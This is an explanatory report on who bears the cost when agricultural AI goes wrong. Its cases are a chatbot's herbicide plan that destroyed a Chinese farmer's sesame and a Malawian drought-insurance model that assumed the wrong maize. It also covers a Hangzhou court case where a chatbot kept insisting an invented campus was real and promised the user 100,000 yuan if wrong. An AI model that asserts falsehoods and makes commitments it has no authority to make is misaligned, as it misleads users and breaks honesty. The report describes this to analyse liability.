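# Who bears the cost when agricultural AI recommendations go wrong

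## How farm AI gives advice, and where a loss can fall

Agricultural AI is software that learns from data about crops, soil, weather or machinery, and whose output shapes what someone does on a farm. The output may be a sentence on a phone, a map, an insurance payment or a spray nozzle that opens. Farmers have always acted on advice that might be wrong, from neighbours, seed dealers and government agronomists, but one AI model can reach millions of farms in the same week. Software also puts more firms and agencies between the data and the field. When a harvest falls short, it is often unclear who should bear the loss.

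### Four kinds of system

An advisory model is software that gives farmers recommendations, such as which product to spray or how much fertilizer to apply. India's government launched a large one, Bharat-VISTAAR, in February 2026. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*, from the government policy institute NITI Aayog, describes an app, a web portal, a voice chatbot and a telephone helpline for smallholders without smartphones. (Smallholders farm small plots, often under two hectares, mostly with family labour.) According to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, the advice draws on the national weather service, a database of market prices, a pest alert system and the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, so one answer about spraying can combine information from several public bodies. Farmers also put such questions to general chatbots like ChatGPT, which weren't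 built for farm advice. Ten hectares of sesame in China were lost in 2026 after a chatbot drew up the herbicide plan.

Other systems provide measurements and leave the decisions to someone else. Remote sensing measures crops or land from a distance, usually by satellite, and a model can turn the images into a map of what grows where or an estimate of yield. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), India's Krishi Decision Support System combines satellite images with weather, soil and government records to produce crop maps, yield estimates and assessments of drought and flood. Officials act on such maps even though the maps contain no instructions.

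Models can also trigger insurance payouts. Under India's national crop insurance scheme, a system named YES-TECH estimates yields from satellite data, and its estimates make up at least 30 percent of the yield assessment. The Press Information Bureau reports that nine states had adopted YES-TECH by January 2025. A companion scheme pays on a weather index. Both schemes are index insurance, which pays according to a measured or modelled index rather than an inspection of the insured's own loss. This is cheap and fast because nobody has to visit every farm.

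Index insurance pays quickly but carries basis risk, the risk that a payout does not match the loss suffered. For example, a policy might pay when a rain gauge records less than 80 millimetres in July. A storm brings the gauge's total to 95 millimetres but misses a farm ten kilometres away, which gets only 40 and loses its crop. The farmer receives nothing. Farmers with good crops also sometimes receive payouts. Using a model instead of a gauge adds another source of error, because its estimate may be wrong even for the place it is meant to describe.

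Finally, some software controls machines directly. See & Spray, from the US manufacturer John Deere, uses cameras on a sprayer's boom to find weeds and open individual nozzles over them. According to John Deere (2025), it scans more than 2,500 square feet a second at up to 15 miles an hour, so no driver could check each decision. In AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026), the product manager Zach Becker explains that the newest version also detects living biomass and can adjust the dose as it goes, putting more fungicide on dense crop and less on thin. A farmer can also reverse the rule and put extra nutrients on thin patches to help them catch up. The cameras measure biomass, but whether a thin patch needs more or less depends on why it is thin.

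One company may sell several of these. Deere sells a data platform and the sprayer, and *Inside John Deere's tech innovation strategy* (Daily, 2026) reports that the company launched an AI assistant called JD in 2026.

### How many farms use them

There is no reliable count of how many farmers use AI. The marketing firm MorganMyers found that 75 percent of US farmers and ranchers had used tools like ChatGPT or Gemini to support their operations, according to AgWired's *MorganMyers Surveys AI Use on the Farm* (2026). Bushel, a farm software company, surveyed more than 1,400 farmers in the United States and Canada and put AI use at 14 percent, according to Farming Portal's *2026 State of the Farm Report Examines Early AI Use* (2026).

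Much of the gap probably comes from the question and the sample. MorganMyers counted anyone who had ever used such a tool, and it surveyed only 166 producers, according to Iowa Capital Dispatch's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields*. The two news accounts also disagree on regular use. Iowa Capital Dispatch reports that 48 percent of all respondents use AI weekly or more, whereas AgWired reports nearly half of the 75 percent, or about 37 percent of respondents at most. A far larger survey, McKinsey's *Global Farmer Insights* (2026), reached 5,500 farmers worldwide between April and July 2026 and found that 17 percent used generative AI for farm tasks and 4 percent paid for it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the share at 34.8 percent of US workers in the second quarter of 2026, but in a category that also includes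 forestry, fishing and hunting. That figure has moved between 27 and 38 percent since mid-2024 without a clear trend. For farmers alone, about one in six is a better guess than three in four.

These surveys cover tools that farmers choose to open, but much farm AI reaches farmers without that choice. In 2025 an Indian pilot sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers by text message. In states that use YES-TECH, a satellite model bears on a farmer's insurance claim whether or not the farmer uses a chatbot. See & Spray covered more than five million acres (about two million hectares) in 2025.

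### From a rainfall record to a harvest

The monsoon pilot is a good example to trace because so many parties handled its recommendation. In much of India, farmers sow when the rains come. A dry spell can kill the seedlings if they sow too early, and the season is short if they sow too late.

The India Meteorological Department and a research group, the Development Innovation Lab-India, blended 125 years of the department's rainfall records with two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and a forecasting system from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The government's mKisan portal then sent the result by text message to farmers in 13 states, in five languages. Five parties therefore had a part in each message.

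Most farm advice then passes through a person. India's pest surveillance system, for example, goes through more than 10,000 extension workers, the field advisers governments employ to help farmers. Elsewhere the adviser may be a private agronomist or the dealer who sells the chemicals. McKinsey found that agronomists were a top influence for 56 percent of farmers, while 6 percent named generative AI tools or AI search as a trusted source. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* describes generative AI as a complement to human expertise that cannot yet stand alone. An adviser who knows the district can catch a bad recommendation, but may also be at fault for passing one on. The monsoon texts went straight to the farmer, with no adviser in between.

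In follow-up surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31 and 52 percent of farmers had changed their planting decisions because of the forecast, mostly in how they prepared the land, when they sowed, and which crops and inputs they chose. These figures don't show whether harvests improved. By the time of sowing, a seed dealer has sold the seed and a lender may have financed it. After several months of rain, heat, insects and weeding, a buyer and perhaps an insurer also become involved.

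An error can enter well before the farmer gets the text, through the ground truth, which is the set of field measurements used to train a model or check its output. For the monsoon forecast, this is the rainfall record. For a satellite yield estimate, it usually comes from a crop-cutting experiment, in which someone harvests and weighs a small, randomly placed plot to estimate the yield of an area. If the measurements are sparse or careless, the model learns their errors, and testing it against the same measurements will not reveal them.

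A model's test results may not hold under other conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Deere's See & Spray, for example, began on fallow fields, where anything green on brown soil is a weed. In corn or soybeans the software has to tell one green plant from another, and for the 2027 model year Deere has added wheat, barley, canola, sugar beets and edible beans. Good performance on bare ground would have been little evidence of how well the system would work in barley. Conditions can also change where a model is already in use, so *Cultivating Accountability in Agricultural AI* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026), by two lawyers at the US firm Jones Walker, recommends repeatedly checking a model's output against verified field results rather than relying on a single audit.

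### Why the cause is hard to prove

Suppose a farmer in Bihar sows early because of a text message and harvests 1.6 tonnes from a hectare that usually gives 2.4. (The numbers are invented.) It is tempting to call the missing 0.8 tonnes the cost of the forecast. The cost of the forecast is really this:

loss from the advice = yield without following it − yield obtained

The field yielded 1.6 tonnes after the farmer followed the forecast, but nobody can observe what it would have yielded if sown on the usual date. It might have yielded 2.3 tonnes, in which case the forecast reduced the harvest by 0.7 tonnes. Or a late flood might have cut the yield to 1.4 tonnes, in which case the advice helped.

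Other things also change in the same season, including the farmer's own decisions. McKinsey reports that fertilizer is often the first major input farmers cut when margins tighten. If a farmer followed a model's advice but also bought less fertilizer, either could explain a poor crop, and the vendor's lawyer will point to the fertilizer. Neighbours who ignored the advice offer some comparison, but their soil, seed and drainage differ. The forecast was also a probability, so if it gave a 70 percent chance of rain by a certain week and the rain came late, it may still have been a good forecast. The farmer can't tell from one season, because that takes a long run of forecasts.

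Experiments can estimate, on average, what the yield would have been under a different treatment. John Deere paid outside researchers and universities to compare See & Spray with ordinary broadcast spraying, which covers the whole field, on soybeans in seven states. The company reports that the See & Spray plots yielded an average of 2 bushels an acre more, and up to 4.8 more. Deere had an interest in the result, but the design is the right one because comparable ground gets each treatment. Even so, an average over seven states cannot establish what happened in one field in one summer. A farmer can run a small version of the experiment by leaving a strip untreated, but the strip has to be set aside before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

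### Who can lose, and how a loss moves

The first loss falls on the farmer, who loses the crop and the money already spent on seed, fuel and chemicals. If the farmer cannot repay a loan, the lender loses too. A vendor may lose a fee and some customers. People who never took the advice can also be harmed, and most of them will never know that it came from a model. Spray can drift onto neighbours' crops, and surplus fertilizer or pesticide can reach water where people downstream drink or fish.

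If a yield model underestimates the harvest, insurers pay for losses that did not happen, and if it overestimates, farmers with ruined crops go unpaid. In India, much of the money for crop insurance is public. Farmers pay 2 percent for food and oilseed crops in the monsoon season, and the government subsidises the rest of the premium. Across the two main schemes, farmers paid about 359 billion rupees between 2016–17 and 2024–25, while claims came to about 1.9 trillion, more than five times as much.

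The farmer bears a loss unless something shifts it to someone else, usually a contract, a court ruling, insurance or public relief.

A contract is the simplest way to decide who bears a loss, and Ramsden and Loring advise farm businesses to settle in writing who pays if an algorithm's failure loses a crop. Vendors tend to offer less. Deere guarantees that See & Spray will save herbicide, and its product page lists a fee of $5 for each acre of growing crop the machine leaves unsprayed (about $12 a hectare). In Deere's own trials, yields under two ways of spraying differed by 2 bushels an acre. That would equal the fee at $2.50 a bushel, but soybeans normally sell for several times that price, so even this ordinary difference is worth more than the fee. Assuming round figures of 50 bushels an acre and $10 a bushel, the whole crop is worth $500 an acre, a hundred times the fee.

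The guarantee puts the $5 at stake but doesn't change who bears the $500. Under the published terms, unsprayed ground counts as a saving even if the cameras missed a weed there, so the fee doesn't depend on whether the decision not to spray was right. Deere has other reasons to avoid misses, since farmers who find weeds at harvest will stop paying.

A court can award more money, but going to court costs much more. Ramsden and Loring list software developers, equipment makers, cloud providers, agronomic consultants, distributors and farm operators among those who may share responsibility for one error. The claimant has to establish each party's part in the error as well as prove what caused the loss. Liability rules differ between countries, and for a smallholder with one hectare, the lawsuit could easily cost more than the crop is worth.

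Crop insurance works best for losses caused by weather. An index policy pays out based on a measure such as rainfall or the district's average yield. If a farmer sprays the wrong product on a model's advice, neither measure changes, so the policy pays nothing even if the whole crop is lost. Policies that involve a farm inspection often cover only named causes, such as hail or drought, which usually don't include bad advice.

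That leaves public relief, which governments tend to grant when many farms suffer together. A single farmer who loses a crop rarely qualifies. If a bad sowing forecast went out by text to 38.8 million phones, farmers might qualify because the damage could be as widespread as in a drought. The government that sent the forecast would also be deciding whether to grant relief.

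## A chatbot's herbicide plan and ten hectares of sesame in China, 2026

On 10 July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, a city in the eastern Chinese province of Anhui, asked a chatbot how to rid his sesame of weeds and insects. The farmer, whom the press calls Mr Wu, sprayed what it recommended, and by the next day the seedlings were dying. Crop losses often have several possible causes, but the spray was almost certainly the only cause of this one. Even so, Mr Wu appears to have borne the whole loss.

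### From fertilizer questions to a drone

Wu had started using the app about a year earlier. He told the news outlet Litchi News that he asked it about everything, including when to spray and fertilize, according to New Express's *农户按AI给的办法喷农药* (2026), a reprint of the original report. He doubted the answers at first, but they seemed sound, and in time he simply followed them.

According to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*, Wu began on 10 July by asking the app about weeds in his rice paddy. He then asked how to deal with weeds and pests in the sesame at the same time, and said he wanted to spray by drone. The app produced a complete plan with two herbicides, haloxyfop-P and fomesafen, and two insecticides, thiamethoxam and an emamectin compound. Wu mixed all four and sprayed the entire field. Both the weeds and the sesame died, and he noticed that the sesame died faster.

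When he asked the app what had gone wrong, it named fomesafen. Pesticide dealers near the farm and agricultural technicians also told Litchi News that fomesafen should not have gone on the field.

The field measured 150 mu, which is 10 hectares or about 25 acres (a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare). The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* gives the area as 10 hectares. Some records give 150 acres, about six times the actual area. This error appears in the OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui*, and in a translated headline listed under the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*, although the incident's own description has the correct area.

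IT Home's *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂* (2026) puts the expected loss at about 150,000 yuan (a little over $20,000), or 15,000 yuan a hectare. This is an early estimate, and reportedly no independent assessor had valued the damage a month after the spraying.

One broadcaster identified the app Wu used as a well-known chatbot, but according to the AI Incident Database, neither the product nor the model has been publicly confirmed. Without that confirmation, outsiders can't put Wu's question to the same model to see whether it repeats the mistake.

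### Why the mixture killed the crop

A herbicide can be used in a growing crop only if it harms the weeds much more than the crop. Haloxyfop blocks an enzyme that grasses need to make fatty acids. Sesame and other broadleaf plants have a different form of the enzyme, so a drone can spray haloxyfop straight over sesame and kill only the grasses. (On the rice that Wu had just asked about, it would have killed the crop, because rice is a grass.)

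Fomesafen is used mainly against broadleaf weeds. It interrupts chlorophyll production, so an intermediate compound builds up in the leaf and, in sunlight, destroys the cell membranes. Soybeans are also broadleaf plants, but unlike sesame seedlings, they break fomesafen down before it does much damage.

The speed of the damage also points to fomesafen, which scorches leaves within a day or so. Haloxyfop usually takes a week or more to kill even a grass, and neither insecticide normally kills seedlings. Video footage showed green, unsprayed land beside the dead sesame, according to Tandian Zhinan's *安徽滁州67岁大爷听AI洒农药* (2026), a self-published post that draws on newspaper reports and should be treated with some caution. Farmers who dispute advice rarely have such a good idea of how the field would have looked without it.

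The plan was wrong about the method as well as the product. The technicians told Litchi News that fomesafen can be used in some other crops, but only as a directed spray, aimed at the weeds and kept off the crop. A drone spraying a whole field from above can't avoid hitting the crop.

Nobody has explained how the app arrived at this mixture. The company's customer service said the software has no knowledge base of its own and assembles answers from public information on the internet. They promised to look for the source. My best guess is a soybean recipe, since growers commonly combine haloxyfop and fomesafen in soybeans to kill grasses and broadleaf weeds in one pass.

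Wu had asked for the same kind of all-in-one treatment for a different broadleaf crop, and there may have been no good answer, because few herbicides kill broadleaf weeds without harming sesame seedlings. An agronomist would probably have suggested haloxyfop for the grasses and hoeing for the other weeds.

Several simple checks could have caught the error. A pesticide label lists the crops the product is approved for. The dealers near Wu's farm knew that fomesafen shouldn't be used on sesame, although no report says whether the dealer who sold it to him asked what it was for. Baixing Guanzhu's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) points out that Anhui also has a public farm advice line, 12316, and extension workers who visit fields. And because fomesafen acts quickly, Wu could have sprayed a single mu and waited two days. Based on the reported loss, that test would have cost him about 1,000 yuan.

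### What a year of good answers was worth

Wu reasonably trusted the app more after a year of useful answers, but those answers were weaker evidence of its reliability than they seemed. If advice on when to fertilize is off by a week, yield may fall slightly and the farmer will probably never notice, so some of the answers Wu remembered as good may have been mediocre.

Even a perfect record would have left a lot of room for a disaster. Suppose that Wu had acted on 100 answers, none of them harmful. (The reports give no count.) If each answer has a probability p of being ruinous, the chance of getting through all 100 safely is:

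(1 − p)^100

If the failure rate is 3 percent, the chance of no failures in 100 answers is still about 5 percent. So 100 answers without a failure can't confidently rule out a failure rate as high as 3 percent. In general, after n answers without a failure, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n.

Whether that is good enough depends on what a failure costs. Checking an answer is worthwhile when:

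p × loss if the answer is wrong > cost of checking

If a call to the advice line costs Wu 30 yuan in time and would reliably catch the error, then with 150,000 yuan of sesame at stake, the call pays for itself when the risk of a ruinous answer is above 1 in 5,000. To be confident that the risk was lower than that, Wu would have needed about 15,000 harmless answers, or one a day for 41 years.

This calculation favors the app because it assumes that questions about fertilizer dates are representative of questions about herbicide mixtures. Skipping the call was probably sensible for the fertilizer questions, since little could go wrong. It became dangerous when a single answer put the whole crop at risk, and the herbicide plan appeared in the same chat window as all the earlier advice.

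### Testing for rare but expensive errors

An overall accuracy score can hide this kind of risk. Two chatbots could each answer 97 of 100 test questions correctly, but one might give slightly wrong sowing dates in its three errors while the other recommends herbicides that kill the crop. They would get the same score, but only the first would be safe to use for spraying.

A 2023 study by Tzachor and colleagues, cited in UC Weed Science's *Be Wary of Relying on Chat GPT for Agricultural Questions*, found significant inaccuracies in ChatGPT's answers to African farmers. Models have improved so much since then that the finding is a poor guide to how often a 2026 app would fail.

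*Asking the right question*, a study of generative AI in farm advice, argues that current tools rely on generic data and rigid measures of quality, and so often ignore the circumstances of smallholders, especially women. It draws on adversarial testing (in which testers try to expose a model's blind spots), discussions with the people affected, and the experience of extension workers.

Adversarial testing would suit pesticide advice. Testers could pair common herbicides with crops that they kill, ask for a spraying plan in the words a farmer would use, and have agronomists count the answers that would destroy the crop. They should report that count separately from the overall score. Under the 3/n rule, a chatbot would have to answer about 3,000 such questions without recommending a plan that would destroy the crop before testers could be confident that its failure rate was below 1 in 1,000.

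The questions would also have to be in farmers' own languages, because product names and units are easily mistranslated. In coverage of Wu's case, TechSpot identified one of the herbicides as flufenacet, a different chemical from fomesafen. Reports also confused mu with acres. That only distorted the size of the field, but the same mistake in a dose could lead a farmer to apply six times too much, or a sixth of what the crop needs.

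A safer design would restrict where the answers come from. City University of Hong Kong's *AI for farmers* describes a chatbot built on a database of all pesticides sold in China, which the team compiled from product manuals. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant entries and gives them to the language model with the question. Bharat-VISTAAR, the Indian government's service, also draws on data from public agricultural bodies.

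A database of this kind helps because it shows which crops a product isn't approved for. Web pages about fomesafen mostly discuss the crops it is used on, and few mention sesame. But if sesame is missing from a list of approved uses, the farmer shouldn't spray fomesafen on it. The language model can still misread or ignore an entry, so a separate program that blocks any product not listed for the farmer's crop would be a stronger safeguard.

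The main argument for farm chatbots is that many farmers have nobody else to ask. UC Weed Science says about 570 million small and medium-sized farms need training. *Grounding AI in practice* (Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, 2025) lists wider reach, lower cost and advice at any hour among the promised benefits. Promised benefits are weaker evidence than measured harvests, but Wu did get a year of advice he found useful. A farmer with no adviser within reach might sensibly accept a higher risk of error than one who can call 12316.

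### What a Chinese court expects of chatbot companies

Six months before Wu sprayed his field, the Hangzhou Internet Court published its decision in China's first case about a company's liability for a chatbot's invented answer. A user had asked about university admissions, and the app described a campus that did not exist and kept stating that it was real. When the user produced proof, the app promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in Hangzhou, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost, and neither side appealed.

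The court gave the promise no legal effect, because an AI system is not a legal person and the company had not authorized it to make commitments. More important for farmers, the court held that generative AI is a service, so fault-based liability applies and the injured party must prove that the other side was careless. The EU's new liability rules count software as a product, which brings it under strict liability, where a producer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful.

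CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by Seagull Song and Wang Mo of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, explains the court's reasoning. The court found that generative AI lacks the stable, inspectable quality standards expected of a product, and that strict liability would burden companies and hold back innovation.

To decide whether the company had been careless, the court examined three duties of care:

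- **Content:** A company must screen strictly for illegal and harmful material. It doesn't have to guarantee that other answers are accurate, since a general chatbot receives too many unpredictable questions for anyone to review every answer.
- **Disclosure:** A company must tell users, prominently, that answers come from AI and may be wrong. For professional questions that involve personal or property safety, it must also give conspicuous warnings at a suitable time and place.
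- **Technology:** A company must use the safeguards that are standard in its industry. The requirements are higher in specialized fields involving life safety or mental health, such as healthcare and counselling.

The Hangzhou company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the app, and showed that it used several layers of safeguards. The court found no fault. It also found no actual harm, because the false answer had not affected the user's later decisions.

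### Would the same reasoning protect the sesame app?

Wu's position is stronger in some respects, because he lost a crop and the link between the advice and the damage is clear. A request for a pesticide mixture to spray over ten hectares is also very plausibly a professional question involving property safety, and the court requires more than a general notice for such questions.

His app did display a line in small type at the top of the conversation, warning that AI output might be wrong and should be verified. Wu said that he had never noticed it, and that a single reminder to be careful would have stopped him. His lawyer could argue that a farmer cannot tell which answers are dangerous from a line shown above every conversation. A warning next to the word "fomesafen" to check that the label lists sesame would have appeared where and when he needed it.

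The lawyer could also argue that, since the app identified fomesafen as the cause once Wu asked, the company could have had it check the plan before showing it. That argument works only if such checks are standard in the industry, and a university project with a pesticide database doesn't prove that they are. The court's examples of fields with higher technical requirements don't include farming either.

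The company would reply that Wu would have saved his crop by following its notice. The court did not require accurate answers, and it judged the Hangzhou notices by how conspicuous they were, so Wu's failure to notice the line would not settle the matter. The company could add that Wu chose to spray the whole field at once and could have read the product labels. Wu said that one reminder would have stopped him, but he said so after the loss, and he had already overlooked the reminder in the notice for a year.

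Lawyers quoted by Tandian Zhinan say the pesticide dealer may also bear some responsibility for failing to ask about the crop. They disagree about how much a small notice protects the company. Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, expects courts to demand more of companies that control the output more and profit more from it, so it could matter whether Wu was a paying customer.

The missing specific warning looks like Wu's best argument. It might let him recover part of his loss, but a court could well make him bear the rest because he didn't check the plan. The Hangzhou decision is also a limited guide because it comes from a court of first instance, whose rulings other Chinese courts don't have to follow, and Song and Wang note that the full judgment was not public when they wrote. They also consider it unsettled what extra safeguards companies owe elderly and other vulnerable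 users when a false answer does real harm.

### Who paid for the sesame

No report up to early September 2026 mentions a lawsuit or compensation. The company's customer service recorded the loss and said it would pass the matter on, but Litchi News had heard nothing more by the time it published its report. On 9 August, Tandian Zhinan wrote that the company had made no offer. Shanxi TV's *你需要知道的AI使用风险* (2026) retold the story on 8 September as a lesson in checking AI recommendations and did not mention a payment. Wu may have settled privately, but as far as anyone has reported, he bore the 150,000 yuan cost himself.

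Crop insurance probably would not have covered Wu's loss because, according to Tandian Zhinan, most of China's government-backed farm policies exclude damage from incorrect pesticide use. To sue, Wu would need the chat record, receipts for the chemicals and an expert assessment of the field, and he would have to pay for the assessment before knowing whether he would win.

Farmers in other spraying disputes have faced similar costs. *Farm drones cut costs, create disputes* (2026) describes a farmer in Jiangsu province whose fox nuts, a water plant grown for its seeds, died after a company sprayed nearby fields by drone. He spent 20,000 yuan of his own money afterwards, equal to 13 percent of Wu's loss. The article also notes that farmers may have to pay compensation if their spray drifts onto a neighbour's crops or fish, so bad advice from a chatbot could also leave a farmer owing money to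 others.

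## A drought insurance model that assumed the wrong maize in Malawi, 2016

In 2016 a severe drought ruined much of Malawi's maize. The government had insured itself against drought for a premium of about $4.7 million, but the insurer's computer model estimated that only 20,594 people were affected, so the policy paid nothing. A field assessment had found about 6.5 million people in need of food. The model assumed a slow-ripening maize that many farmers no longer grew. When the insurer corrected this, the estimate rose to about 2 million and the policy paid $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the president declared an emergency.

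The insurer was African Risk Capacity (ARC), which the African Union set up in 2012 to help governments prepare for disasters. Its insurance company sells policies to governments, not farmers, and each government agrees in advance how it would spend a payout on relief. In *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid, Reeves (2017) found that the villagers he interviewed knew nothing about ARC.

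### From rainfall to a payout

ARC's policies are index insurance, and the index comes from a model called Africa RiskView. The model starts with satellite estimates of rainfall for each ten-day period of the season. As African Risk Capacity's *Drought* explains, it then applies a crop water index from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. In simplified form:

water index = 100 × water the crop received ÷ water the crop needed

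In the model, a crop that never runs short of water scores 100. Besides rainfall, African Risk Capacity (2019) lists inputs including the type of crop, the soil's capacity to hold water, the start of the season and the length of the growing period. Malawi's version assumed that farmers sowed as soon as 20 millimetres of rain fell in ten days, and that the soil could carry up to 50 millimetres of unused rain into the next ten days.

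The model compares each district's index with a benchmark, which for Malawi was the median of the previous five seasons. Where the index falls short, the model uses data on how vulnerable the population is to estimate the number of people affected. It multiplies that number by the cost of helping one person, set at $42 in Malawi, to get a response cost for the whole country. Malawi's policy then paid a share of the cost above a threshold. Reeves calculates from ARC's data that the share was about 27 percent:

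payout = 27% × (modelled response cost − $58.58 million), up to $30 million

At $42 per person, the cost reaches the threshold at about 1.39 million people. The first result was 20,594 people, which put the cost at less than $900,000. The eventual payout implies a cost of about $88.6 million, which corresponds to about 2.1 million people.

Africa RiskView contains no machine learning; people wrote its rules and chose its settings. But a machine-learning yield model could fail for the same reason, because it learns from past seasons, which become a less reliable guide when farmers change what they plant (a distribution shift). The fault would also be harder to find, because a trained model usually has no setting for the growing period like the one ARC could look up and change in Africa RiskView before running it again.

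### Ninety-day maize

Before selling a policy, ARC and the government's experts adapt the model to the country, a step ARC calls customisation. For Malawi, they assumed that farmers grew maize that ripens in 120 to 140 days. Artemis' *African Risk Capacity in $8m parametric insurance payout to Malawi* reports that the government disputed the result and asked for a reassessment. ARC and researchers from the Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources then surveyed households. They found that farmers had switched in recent years to maize that ripens in 90 days, and that the season's rain had been particularly bad for it, as African Risk Capacity (2016) announced that November. According to Reeves, the researchers found that this faster-ripening maize made up 60 percent of the maize planted.

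Fast-ripening maize can escape a drought that comes late in the season. A dry spell in the middle is more dangerous, because the plant has little time left to benefit from later rain. In an invented example, slow maize needs 500 millimetres of water and a dry spell leaves it 60 short, giving it an index of 88. Fast maize sown on the same day needs only 360 millimetres, but it is already flowering when the rain stops and ends up 130 short, giving it an index of 64. If the district's benchmark is 80, the model finds a drought only if its inputs specify that farmers grow the fast maize.

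A district that drops below its benchmark can add many people to the count at once. The national total must then pass the policy's threshold before the insurance pays anything. Because of these two thresholds, a modest change to one input can turn no payout into a payout of millions of dollars. In Malawi, the correction multiplied the estimated number of people affected by almost a hundred.

The slow-maturing maize survived the drought, according to VOA's *Drought Insurance 'An Experiment That Failed' in Malawi*, so the model may have been roughly right about the crop it assumed. ARC also found that the satellite rainfall data agreed with Malawi's rain gauges, so finding the error required asking farmers what they had planted rather than checking the weather data more carefully.

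Testing the model against past droughts wouldn't have been enough either, because settings that describe the farms of ten years ago can fit the droughts of that time very well even if farming has since changed. In an internal presentation that Reeves obtained, ARC suggested that the mistake may have arisen because the team focused on matching the outcomes of past droughts instead of current farming.

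The change of maize may not account for all of the jump to 2 million. Reeves reports that ARC had tried the faster maize in an earlier check, and that the count rose but stayed too low for a payout. It passed the threshold only after the university supplied better data. By then ARC knew how far its result was from the government's, and a model with dozens of adjustable settings can often be made to fit one known answer. The household survey gave ARC good grounds for changing the maize setting, but six months after the announcement ActionAid could find no published analysis that would let outsiders repeat the calculation.

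### Which inputs matter most

While settling the dispute, ARC asked the World Bank to review the model. *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness* (Bavandi, 2017), a technical note for the bank's disaster risk programme, describes the five-day review, which covered maize in Malawi, millet in Niger and rangeland in Mauritania. For Malawi, the reviewers made 40 changes to the model's settings, one at a time, and reran the seasons from 1984 to 2016.

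Across all those seasons, cutting the growing period to 90 days changed the results more than any of the other 39 changes. In seasons with large losses, the growing period again had the most influence, followed by the rule for when farmers sow and the soil's capacity to hold water. The largest swing from any single input in those seasons was $115 million, more than the average modelled loss of $78 million.

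Bavandi then changed several settings together to imitate plausible user mistakes. Two-thirds of the time, the result in large-loss seasons stayed within about $50 million, or roughly 60 percent, of the original. Under Malawi's policy, a $50 million difference above the threshold changes the payout by $13.5 million, almost three times the premium. Bavandi considers the 60 percent margin relatively good for a region with so little data, since even mature commercial models of well-monitored areas have errors of at least 30 percent for rare events.

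Most changes to a single setting lowered the modelled losses, but the correction in 2016 raised them. The direction of the error therefore depends on the season as well as the setting, so ARC couldn't solve the problem by adding a safety margin.

The exercise measured precision, meaning how much the output moves when the inputs do, rather than accuracy, and a model can give steady answers that are all wrong. ARC's staff also helped choose the scenarios. The ranking is still useful because it shows where to spend money on field checks. If ARC had run the same five-day test before it sold the policy, the growing period would have been the first thing to verify in the field. The government also had reason to question the assumed growing period, since its subsidy programme gave farmers seed coupons and had promoted hybrid varieties, the kind that ripened in 90 days.

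### ActionAid's criticism and ARC's reply

ActionAid called the policy an experiment that had failed Malawi. Reeves describes Africa RiskView as a black box that even the government's specialists, who had repeatedly asked ARC for more training, struggled to follow. ARC rejected the findings and said that the platform was robust, that the model had performed as expected given its settings, and that ARC had worked closely with Malawian experts to customise those settings.

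ARC is right that the fault lay in an input both sides had agreed to, but the payout Malawi had bought depended on the engine as well as the inputs. The engine had weaknesses too, some of which ARC conceded in the internal presentation. It ignored the season's actual temperatures, which had dried out the crop faster than the model estimated. It also treated a given water shortage as equally harmful at every stage of growth, although maize suffers most around flowering. ARC's presenters thought that such errors usually "more or less cancel each other out" but had all gone in the same direction in Malawi. If a model is right only because its errors cancel, nobody can know in advance in which season they won't.

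Reeves also criticises the five-season benchmark. Most of those seasons had been dry, so the model showed below-normal conditions in only two districts, both in the centre, while field assessors found the south worst hit. Lengthening the benchmark to ten years ranked only 28th of Bavandi's 40 changes, so the benchmark's length matters little in most seasons. It matters more after a run of droughts, when a short benchmark makes dry weather look normal and families have used up their reserves.

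The gap between 20,594 and 6.5 million exaggerates the model's error. The field assessment counted everyone who would be short of food, including people still recovering from the floods and drought of 2015 and people who could no longer afford maize. Africa RiskView is meant to count only people affected by the current season's drought. This difference may explain much of the gap between 2 million and 6.5 million that remained after the correction, but it cannot explain why the first result missed the south of the country altogether.

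ActionAid's broader objection is that Malawi shouldn't have bought drought insurance at all, even with a perfect model. The policy was designed to pay about once in five years, and five premiums would cost roughly $24 million. A reserve fund avoids the insurer's costs and can also pay for a flood or a pest. Kramer, Rusconi and Glauber (2020), in *Five Years of Regional Risk Pooling*, a study funded on ARC's behalf, agree that reserves and credit suit frequent droughts better. They still conclude that ARC's benefits to poor households exceed its costs, mainly because early relief prevents families from selling what they own, so their argument depends on the money arriving early.

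### Who bore the delay

Malawi planned for a payout in May 2016 and food distribution by August. In May, maize cost over 60 percent more than its three-year average for the season. In July the government and its partners put the cost of the response at $395 million, of which $304 million was still unfunded. ARC announced the payout in mid-November, and the money came two months later.

The $8.1 million payout came to about $1.25 for each of the 6.5 million people in need, or 52 cents after subtracting the premium. The planned response cost $395 million, about $61 a person, so the insurance covered 2 percent of it. If the model had counted all 6.5 million people, the policy would have paid its maximum of $30 million, or $4.62 each, and most of the response would still have been uninsured. The wrong maize assumption therefore reduced the payout by at most about $22 million and delayed it by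 up to eight months.

Families bore the consequences of the delay. In the southern district of Nsanje, women told Reeves that the drought had emptied their village savings groups and left many of their neighbours deep in debt. Some women had turned to sex work to buy food for their children. The government and aid agencies paid for what relief there was.

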